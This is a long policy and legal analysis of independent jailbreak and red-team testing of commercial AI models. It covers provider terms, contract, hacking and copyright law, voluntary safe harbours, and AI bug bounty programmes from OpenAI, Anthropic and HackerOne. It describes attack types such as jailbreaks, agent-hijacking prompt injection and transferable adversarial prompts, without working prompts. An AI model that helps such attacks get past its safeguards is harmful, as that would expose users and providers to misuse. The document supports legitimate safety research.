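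Governments can also cut off access at short notice. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HLTH (2026) reports that the concerns behind the controls arose from Amazon research describing ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic worked with Amazon and the authorities on a better safety classifier. After the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again but restored Mythos 5 only to an initial group of approved US organisations.

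This is an awkward precedent for jailbreak researchers. Amazon's work led to a better safeguard, which is what red teamers hope for, but it also led to the suspension of a model that other people were using, including anyone testing it at the time. A provider might reasonably become more nervous about what outsiders publish.

The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. A power company outside the US could meet all the technical requirements and still have to wait for a review involving a foreign government.

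### How refusals shrink a comparison

Suppose a team wants to have models from five providers each attack the other four. That makes 20 ordered pairs of attacker and target. Order matters because Claude attacking Gemini is a different test from Gemini attacking Claude.

If one of the five providers refuses both roles, the number of pairs drops by 40%, from 20 to 4 × 3 = 12. If two providers refuse both roles, only 3 × 2 = 6 pairs remain. If one provider refuses only to be a target, the comparison loses the four pairs aimed at its model and keeps the other 16.

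The losses are larger if the team also wants a judge from a third provider, so that no company's models grade attacks they wrote or received. There are then 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible combinations of attacker, target and judge.

| Refusals | Attacker and target pairs | Combinations with a separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 |
| One provider refuses the target role only | 16 | 48 |
| One provider refuses every role | 12 | 24 |
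| Two providers refuse every role | 6 | 6 |

The standard terms, applied literally, are much more restrictive than any row in this table. If a fifth provider allowed testing, a team with no special permission from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI could run only the four pairs that target the fifth provider's model. Some of those pairs might also be prohibited, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict using their models as the attacker.

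Claude is easier to replace as the attacker than as the target. A team that can't use Claude to write its attacks can use a downloadable model, perhaps with weaker results, but a test of how well Claude resists attack has to be run on Claude.

Refusals can also distort the average. A provider that suspects its safeguards are weak has more reason to refuse, so the remaining models may look safer than the industry as a whole. They could also look less safe if a provider with strong safeguards refuses for commercial reasons. A paper should therefore list which providers refused and not present its average as covering all five.

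### Do the terms deter research?

Supporters of independent testing believe that AI providers' terms of use limit it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that AI companies "often block safety research" through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The brief also points out that many leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal and technical protection.

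The letter is good evidence that people in the field were worried. It doesn't show how many of them abandoned a project, and people who sign a letter asking for protection are more likely than others to feel they need it. The Stanford brief adds less evidence than it might seem to, because it summarises the study by Longpre and colleagues and shares several of its authors.

The argument against strong deterrence is that academics have published many jailbreak studies anyway, under their own names and university affiliations. If the terms deterred most academics, there would be far fewer of these studies.

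But those papers come from people who went ahead with testing, and the terms could still have changed which models they attacked, how many prompts they sent or what they released afterwards. If a paper leaves out Claude without explaining why, the omission is weak evidence that the usage policy deterred the team, who may instead have run out of money or lived in an unsupported country.

Changes in the terms offer a better test. If the ban on bypassing safeguards that OpenAI added to its business agreement after November 2023 deterred academics, the share of new jailbreak papers that tested OpenAI's models should have fallen relative to the share that tested models whose terms stayed the same. Researchers could measure this from published papers. The comparison would be imperfect, because rival models were also improving and OpenAI's enforcement may have changed at the same time.

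A survey could reach people whom a count of papers misses because they never published, as long as it did not recruit only published jailbreak researchers. University legal offices and ethics committees would be useful to ask because they see proposals that never become papers.

On present evidence, the terms have not stopped jailbreak research, but they probably affect who takes part. A professor at a famous university can expect journalists and company staff to notice if a provider bans their account. A doctoral student whose whole department shares one API account has more to lose, and a cautious supervisor might refuse to approve the testing.

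### The pull of downloadable models

Testers who want to avoid providers' terms can work on models they have downloaded. Some clearly do, but researchers have other good reasons to prefer these models, so their popularity in jailbreak papers does not show how much the terms deter testing. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internal activations as it responds, which no ordinary API account allows. They also pay no fee per query. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a provider can retire a commercial model before the paper has been through peer review.

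However, downloadable models differ from the ones most people use. A team that downloads the weights can test the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but not the classifiers that a company such as Anthropic runs around its hosted models.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed attack prompts on downloadable models and then tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% of the time against Claude. The researchers could find that gap only by sending the prompts to Claude, which Anthropic's current policy forbids without prior authorization.

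## Are the terms enforceable against a good-faith tester?

If a university team jailbreaks Claude without authorization, Anthropic could close the team's account, claim damages for breach of contract, or argue that the attack broke a law on computer access or copyright. Account closure is by far the most likely.

Contract law mostly ignores the reason for a breach, so a researcher who jailbreaks a model to make it safer has still breached the provider's terms. Motive can matter later, when an arbitrator calculates damages or a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

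### Why closing an account needs no court

A provider runs its models on computers it controls, so it can stop answering a customer's requests, and the customer has to start any legal action. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, a university whose account is suspended must first try to settle the dispute informally, which can take 60 days. After that it can begin arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial, and has to pay the filing fees. Either side may go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", but that wording doesn't describe a request to restore an account.

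A tester who sues OpenAI over a suspension and wins might still recover little, because the agreement normally caps OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A laboratory that had spent $3,000 in that period could usually recover no more than that, even if the suspension ruined a year's work.

Showing that a clause is unenforceable does not give a customer a right to an account. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, accept that an AI company can generally refuse access to anyone. They mention one company, hiQ, that won an injunction to stop LinkedIn from blocking it, but hiQ was collecting profiles that were already public. A jailbreak tester needs the provider's computers to generate a new reply to every prompt, and a court is much less likely to order that.

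### What a provider could win for breach of contract

A testing team would struggle to deny that it had a contract. Most US courts enforce online terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, enforces terms that users click to accept but not terms that a company merely posts on its site. Sign-in pages like ChatGPT's, which mention the terms near the button, fall in between. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had copied public Facebook and Instagram posts, because Bright Data could reach them without logging in. Researchers run large jailbreak studies through an API account, so they can't use that defence.

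OpenAI would have to take a claim for money to arbitration, but it could ask a court for an injunction to stop the testing. It is less clear that this exception to arbitration would let it block a paper, since publishing results the team already has is not a use of the service. An arbitrator's decision also sets no precedent, so a win for either side would do little to settle the law for the next tester.

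The amount at stake depends on which part of the agreement the customer broke. Section 3.3 bans jailbreaking and the training of competing models.

| Claim against the customer | Can it include indirect losses, such as lost profits? | Does the 12-month cap apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of most other sections | No | Yes |
| Breach of section 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Yes | No |
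| Covering a third party's claim against OpenAI | The customer pays what OpenAI owes the third party | No |

If a laboratory breaches section 3.3, OpenAI can therefore claim lost profits, but a laboratory that spent $3,000 would still owe at most $3,000. OpenAI would spend more than that on lawyers. The newer version of the agreement also has a 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas.

OpenAI could try to get around the cap by calling a deliberate jailbreak "willful misconduct", a phrase the agreement doesn't define. California law governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, and courts there generally require that the person knew serious harm was likely or recklessly ignored the danger, not just that the act was deliberate. A team would have a good answer to the charge if it kept the harmful replies on a secure server, but not if it posted working instructions for a poison.

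OpenAI would probably also struggle to prove a loss. The team paid for its prompts. OpenAI could count the staff time it spent investigating the account, but the amount might be small. If customers left after reading about the study, OpenAI would have to show that they left because of the breach and not because of the weakness the study found. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone. A rival that trained a model on OpenAI's outputs could cause larger losses, although Henderson and Lemley expect even those to be "hard to ascertain".

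Third-party claims are a bigger financial risk. The customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to prohibited use or to the customer's inputs and outputs. Suppose the team publishes transcripts in which the model falsely accuses a real politician of taking bribes, and the politician sues OpenAI. OpenAI could pass the damages and legal fees on to the university, with no cap. The team could avoid most of this risk by removing real names before publication.

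OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in the outputs to the customer, so it can't readily sue for copyright infringement when someone publishes transcripts. It has to rely on the contract, which binds only the customer, not a stranger who downloads the transcripts and trains a model on them.

Even the customer's promise may end when the agreement does, because the agreement doesn't list section 3.3 among the provisions that remain in force afterward. A former customer could argue that it can now train a competing model on old outputs. OpenAI would probably reply that the restriction applied to those outputs from the start, but the agreement doesn't clearly say so.

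### Does copyright law override the terms?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many AI terms may be unenforceable even against a customer who clicked "I agree". US copyright requires a human author, so most model outputs have no copyright, and they think the same is probably true of model weights. A provider that forbids customers to train on outputs is therefore using a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Federal copyright law can override, or "pre-empt", a state-law contract claim if the claim protects the same rights as copyright or interferes with what Congress intended.

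Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that it almost never should, because a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022, when Genius, a song lyrics website, claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court dismissed the claim because it was essentially about copying. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, dismissed similar claims by X against Bright Data, writing that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" over its users' posts.

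Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the most likely to fail, because these bans closely resemble the terms in the Genius case. Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users who infringed someone else's copyright. Henderson and Lemley see the same weakness in that threat, which Midjourney has since removed.

Their argument is much less useful to someone who has jailbroken a model, because a ban on jailbreaking limits how customers use a service, whether or not they copy its output. Henderson and Lemley expect rules on responsible use to survive legal challenges more often, especially if they are specific and have little to do with copying. So the university team might successfully challenge a ban on training its classifier and still have breached the terms through the attack that produced the data.

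Providers can defend even the training ban in several ways. They can sue where courts follow *ProCD*, if their contracts allow it. Judge Alsup also distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length, so a university with a negotiated order form would have a weaker case than one that accepted the standard terms online. If an arbitrator found one of OpenAI's clauses unenforceable, the agreement calls for narrowing that clause only as far as necessary and leaving the rest in place.

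There is also a policy case for enforcement, because terms of use can restrict some harmful uses that the First Amendment might prevent the US government from banning. Henderson and Lemley recognise this benefit but would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit, partly because companies have more incentive to enforce the terms that protect their business.

### Why providers have been slow to sue

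As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude but did not announce a lawsuit. According to Fortune (2026), it called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers.

AI companies have a reason not to sue over breaches of their terms, because a strong ruling in their favour would help website owners sue them. The companies train their models on text copied from websites, many of which forbid this in their own terms. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, observes that website owners enforce these bans only loosely because it isn't always clear when the bans are enforceable. Henderson and Lemley suggest that similar caution may explain why Google has not taken legal action against the companies that reportedly copy videos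 from YouTube.

A dispute between two legal-research companies is a better guide to when contract claims over AI reach court. Fastcase licensed its database to Alexi under a contract that limited how Alexi could use it. According to Proskauer, a law firm, Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train a competing commercial AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, among other claims. Alexi denies wrongdoing, and on 10 December 2025 it asked the court to restore its access while the case continues, Proskauer reports. Fastcase has a specific licence and a competitor it can blame for lost business, whereas a provider suing a university over a jailbreak paper would have no competitor to blame and no obvious loss.

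Terms can still deter people even if the provider never sues. Henderson and Lemley point out that corporate users may obey a doubtful clause to avoid a long legal fight, even one they would probably win. A university's legal office could easily make the same choice. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Without a penalty, a company loses little by including a clause that no court would uphold.

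### Competition law

US competition law generally lets a company refuse to deal with a rival. Courts are more suspicious of a company that deals with rivals only if they agree not to compete. In 2024, for example, a judge allowed a case to proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving better API access to companies that signed noncompetition agreements. Anthropic may therefore face less antitrust risk if it cuts OpenAI off completely than if it sells OpenAI access under a ban on building competing products.

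Henderson and Lemley also cite a California statute that voids noncompete agreements. The statute may not void AI providers' terms, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that courts should judge such restrictions between businesses by their actual effect on competition.

None of this helps an academic much against a jailbreaking ban. The ban applies equally to people who have no plans to compete, and a university that sells no AI service would struggle to show that the ban had harmed competition.

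### Can a contract forbid publishing the results?

Software companies have long tried to control what customers publish about their products. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its permission. It objected when a magazine published a firewall comparison unfavourable to one of its products. New York's attorney general later sued the company, and a New York trial court ruled against it in *People v. Network Associates* (2003).

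The Network Associates ruling is narrower than its reputation. The company had presented its restriction under the words "rules and regulations", which the court found could mislead customers into thinking the law required it. The judge did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is void. A provider that states the same ban plainly in its contract, as Google does when it restricts disclosure of some preview models' outputs, could therefore argue that the decision doesn't apply.

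The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a later federal law, may protect some testers better. It voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of a product or service. A researcher with a personal account could rely on it to publish a comparison of chatbots, but it doesn't give permission for the jailbreak that produced the results. It may not protect a university or company that holds the account in its own name, because neither is an individual.

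### Customers in Europe

OpenAI applies Irish law to business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the American argument that copyright law overrides contracts is of little use to them. European law may even favour the provider on this point. The airline Ryanair sued a price-comparison company, PR Aviation, for collecting flight data in breach of its website's terms. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if EU database law does not protect a database, that law does not stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. Genius's lack of copyright weakened its claim in New York, but would not have done so under the Ryanair decision. National contract law can still limit unfair terms, although many of those protections cover consumers and not universities.

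### Is jailbreaking a form of hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or "exceed authorized access". It allows civil lawsuits as well as criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI developers could use it against researchers, though they noted that the legal analysis is complicated.

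Testers used to face greater legal risk because some courts held that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorized access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that "merely testing in ways contrary to the terms of service" could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depending on which court heard the case.

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided the same year, concerned research much like independent AI testing. Academics wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited fake accounts, so the researchers sued the government before starting, to establish that they would not be committing a crime. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers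 no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it. The decision does not bind other courts, and the websites could still sue for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department forbade this, but his login was valid and he was entitled to use the database for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does that only by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a company can no longer bring a claim under the Act just because a user of a public website broke its terms. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

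Like Van Buren, a logged-in user who jailbreaks a model has a valid account and a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that the model's safeguards distinguish the two cases because they act as a technical barrier around the answers the provider wants to block. Henderson and Lemley call it "a stretch" to treat jailbreaking as hacking, since the user never fakes a password or gets past a restriction in the computer code. They have the better argument for ordinary jailbreaks, because the harmful answer usually doesn't exist until the model writes it and so is hard to describe as a part of the computer that the user entered.

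Other tests carry more risk. If a tester uses prompt injection to make an assistant open another customer's files, the tester has reached stored data that was off limits. Returning after a ban is also risky. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, a company that collected its users' Facebook data, violated the Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. That decision came before *Van Buren*, but a banned tester who opens a new account would still take a much larger legal risk than one who breaks the usage policy on an active account.

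A company that sues under the Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and a few hundred prompts are unlikely to cost a provider that much. Providers could also bring an older claim for interference with their property, but California requires actual harm to the computers. X got such a claim past an early challenge in November 2024 by alleging that automated copying had caused server failures. The claim is unlikely to succeed against a tester who stays within the provider's rate limits.

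### The Justice Department's good-faith policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone, and they must use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer. The Department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public.

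A prompt-injection study fits the research policy fairly well if the team uses its own test accounts and reports what it finds. A study of whether a model gives worse medical advice to women fits less easily, because biased advice is not obviously a security flaw. That team would have to rely on the part of the policy about terms of service, or on *Van Buren*.

The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or affect a provider's right to sue, and the Department can change it. It is most useful to a tester as evidence that federal prosecutors are not looking for cases like this.

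It also leaves other criminal laws in place. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers who probe a model's guardrails may feed it false information. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception, so telling a model a made-up story should not be enough. A tester who lied to a provider's staff to get free research credits would be at much greater legal risk.

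### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film, and restricts tools made for that purpose. The law could matter to jailbreakers because models sometimes memorise passages from copyrighted books, and providers train them not to reproduce those passages. A provider might claim that bypassing this safeguard circumvents an access control.

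Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions to the ban. In the last round, researchers asked for one for "trustworthiness" research on AI, and the Justice Department supported an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused.

In refusing the exemption, the Copyright Office took the view, as Henderson and Lemley explain, that bypassing a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under section 1201, so researchers didn't need one. That view helps testers, because a provider that sued would have to argue against the Office's stated position. But a court could disagree with the Office, and an exemption would have given testers more certainty.

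The provider would also find it hard to describe its safeguards as an effective lock, because ordinary users sometimes get past them by accident. It would have to say that its model contains copyrighted works, and authors who are suing AI companies could quote that in court.

These arguments apply to prompts, but a tester who broke through a login system or encryption to reach a provider's software would face much greater legal risk. A separate exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, but it has its own conditions and doesn't excuse a breach of the hacking law.

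The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals for the next round of exemptions on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider after objections. It has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, including medical-device repair. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March 2027. A new exemption for AI research would have to fit one of those ten classes and would take effect in October 2027 at the earliest.

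## Would a voluntary safe harbour solve the problem?

A provider that wants outsiders to test its models could promise not to sue them and not to close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more, because a provider can close an account without going to court. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make both promises. Companies' public statements since then deal mostly with lawsuits.

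### The two promises

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research that followed its published rules. It would waive any terms that prohibited the research, treat the tester as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and bring no anti-circumvention claim under copyright law. If someone else sued the tester, the company would say that the research was done in good faith. That would help only a little if a university faced a libel claim over a published transcript, because the company would not have promised to pay the university's lawyers.

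Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also arrange independent and timely review of research proposals, hear appeals, and restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and biased advice as well as security flaws. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

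The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. The proposal would not change criminal law.

### Who would vouch for a researcher

A company that leaves an account open needs a way to tell a researcher from a criminal. One option in the proposal is to let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, authorise its own people and answer for any misuse of those keys. Longpre and colleagues suggest a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme in which companies and public bodies share computing resources with researchers. They note that the University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social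 media data.

The other option is to review suspensions afterwards and have researchers register beforehand to make the review easier. Suppose the university team registers a six-month jailbreak study, giving its API key, the investigators' names, the sensitive topics and the dates. In the third month, the provider's system flags 400 prompts about fraud. The provider looks up the key and checks whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the prompts match the registered topics and dates, and whether the team has broken the disclosure rules. If fraud was a registered topic and the team has followed the rules, the account should stay open.

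The provider could still suspend the account if it had other concerns, but it would have to give the team's supervisor or institution a reason. The team could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The proposal gives 30 days as an example of a fair timeline, so even a successful appeal could leave a month-long gap in the data.

### The security practice it borrows from

Software companies have spent about three decades working out how to deal with outsiders who find flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and the two agree on when to publish. The company's vulnerability disclosure policy covers which systems people may test, how to report a flaw and what to avoid. A bug bounty also pays the finder. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders has made companies release fixes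 much faster.

The researchers who signed the March 2024 open letter wanted AI safety testers to be treated like people who test ordinary software. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their argument, software testers are protected by companies' promises, settled disclosure norms and the Justice Department's good-faith policy, while AI safety testers have nothing comparable. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that the US Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protections for security research but has not done so for AI safety research.

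The practice fits AI models less well than software. A software flaw can usually be fixed, after which the attack stops working. A jailbreak may work in three of a hundred attempts, and the provider may change the model before anyone repeats the test. Bias is even harder to report because it is a difference in rates across many answers, which no single transcript can prove. One event at the DEF CON hacking conference addressed this by asking participants for statistically valid reports and having an independent panel settle disputes. A bounty form that requires one reproducible example would not suit statistical evidence.

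### What companies offered in 2024

None of the seven developers in the 2024 comparison offered full protection. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over security research, but kept discretion over when that promise applied. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its own promise to include "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found its limits unclear. They recorded no safe harbour at Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

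Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no formal safe harbour, but its usage policy went further than the others' by allowing adversarial attacks on its API. Testers had to report harmful outputs immediately and use them only to document the results responsibly. A company could therefore permit jailbreak research by including a single sentence in its standard terms.

### What the bounties cover now

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors through August 2025 and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 vendors had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Two thirds of those policies had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI.

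| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most interested in flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' intellectual property. They also had reasonable grounds for excluding jailbreaks. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's session and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that testers "cannot consistently" reproduce.

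These are good reasons not to pay for a jailbreak but much weaker reasons to forbid one, since a company could offer no reward and still promise not to punish whoever found the problem. Most bounty policies do not make this distinction, so a decision about the company's budget also limits the tester's protection.

Google takes reports of abuse risks through a separate channel. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to refine what it pays. IBM (2025) has a safe harbour for good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", but that phrase would not obviously cover a study of whether a model gives women worse medical advice.

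### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that do not count as security flaws. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes over someone's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. The hijacking attacks must work at least half the time, which excludes less reliable attacks that could still harm many users of a popular product.

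OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks except in private campaigns, which the company has run on subjects such as biological risks in GPT-5. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. Bias could lead directly to harm but lack such a remedy. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts, so a tester who wants to rely on OpenAI's 2024 wording should check that the programme's current rules still include it.

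That check matters because OpenAI's bounty covers reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, while its usage policies forbid customers to extract "protected reasoning". Without a waiver, a tester could earn a reward for a report that also shows they broke the policies.

Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them. A tester who found a jailbreak without prior authorization and reported it this way would be giving Anthropic a written account of how they broke its usage policy.

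Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it decides, in its "sole determination", is a good-faith effort to follow its bounty policy. Jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, so a tester could not safely assume that the promise covers them. The policy also does not commit Anthropic to leaving testers' accounts open.

Anthropic has other programmes for particular jailbreaks. An invitation-only bounty announced in 2025 offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards. In 2026 the company began accepting reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Fable 5. It proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability scores 0. The scale is sensible for deciding which hacking risk to fix first, but it gives no credit for showing that a model insults people or invents medical advice.

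### Secrecy

Anthropic's bounty policy supports a researcher's right to publish, but it forbids disclosing a flaw to the public or any third party before Anthropic gives written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but this acknowledgement doesn't give the researcher permission to publish.

Comparing several providers makes this worse. If four providers agree to publication after 90 days and the fifth takes seven months, the team must either wait or publish without the fifth provider's results. A fixed period would also stop a company from delaying an unflattering paper by not answering an email.

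| Question | 2024 proposal | OpenAI's safety bounty | Anthropic's public bounty | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are jailbreaks covered? | Yes | Only in private campaigns | No | Yes, if the programme includes the model |
| Are bias and similar flaws covered? | Yes | Case by case | No | Potentially, on the same condition |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | No rule in the announcement | Anthropic | Both sides, with best practice as a fallback |
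| Is there a promise not to sue? | Yes | None in the announcement | Yes, for research under the policy | Yes |
| Is there a promise about accounts? | Yes | None in the announcement | No | None in the guide |
| When may the tester publish? | Usually after 90 days | No rule in the announcement | After written confirmation | No rule in the guide |

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, including Anthropic. On 20 January 2026 it published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which its customers can choose to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree to treat the research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims.

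Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's 2022 policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's new standard expressly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In its guide for customers, HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

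This answers two of the complaints in the 2024 proposal, but adopting the safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. A company could display HackerOne's AI safe-harbour badge while its bounty still excluded jailbreaks, and a tester would have to work out whether the badge or the exclusion applied.

A listing under a safe harbour standard does not replace reading the programme's policy, because the two can conflict. This has already happened with HackerOne's older standard for ordinary security research. The record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May lists it as protected by that standard, which does not let the company alone decide what counts as good faith. Anthropic's own text for the programme left that decision to its "sole determination" and excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

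### When one flaw affects several companies

In 2025, Longpre and others followed the safe-harbour proposal with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne lists it among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour. The later FLARE-AI work adopts the paper's broad idea of a flaw, which includes security holes, safety problems and other undesirable effects.

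FLARE-AI is a tool for reporting attacks that work on several companies' models, which cross-model testers often find. Its creators compared 12 existing reporting channels. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models.

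With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form and can send the report to several developers, public bodies and incident databases. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form would save testers a lot of repeated work, but it does not give them permission to run the test. Testers without authorization could easily use it to report their own breaches of terms to several companies at once.

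### Could criminals hide behind the promise?

One worry is that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. The legal safe harbour addresses this worry well because its protection depends on what the person did. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud people would fail the conditions, however they described themselves. The company could still sue them, and the safe harbour would not bind prosecutors in any case.

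Accounts are harder to protect because the provider has to judge requests as they arrive. Anthropic has already reported fraud through educational accounts and research programmes. Registration would help, since few criminals can get a university department to confirm their project. Labelling research traffic is also practical, because participants in Anthropic's bounty must already create accounts with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne name in every request.

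But a provider that can recognise a tester's requests can also treat them differently. It could, for example, apply stricter filters to labelled traffic, and the study would then overstate the protection ordinary users get. To reduce this risk, the university could hold the list of registered keys and let the provider consult it only after a key has triggered an alarm.

### Some answers are dangerous whoever asks

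The safe harbour proposal requires researchers to obey the law, report promptly and keep sensitive details confidential. However, it covers everything the usage policy forbids and has no special rule for the most dangerous material. Working instructions for a biological weapon, for example, are dangerous even when an academic researcher has them.

A better safe harbour would exclude a short list of subjects and leave them to invited testers, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their private bounties. For everything else, it could borrow a rule from Anthropic's public bounty, under which testers go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists. The exclusion would stop outsiders from freely checking the safeguards that matter most, but they could still study fraud, bias, privacy and bad medical advice. The company should not be able to lengthen the list on its own, because it could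 then exclude any subject that embarrassed it.

Sexual images of children need separate treatment because possessing them can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to stop reports involving such images at the first stage and direct the person reporting to the proper authorities.

### New gatekeepers

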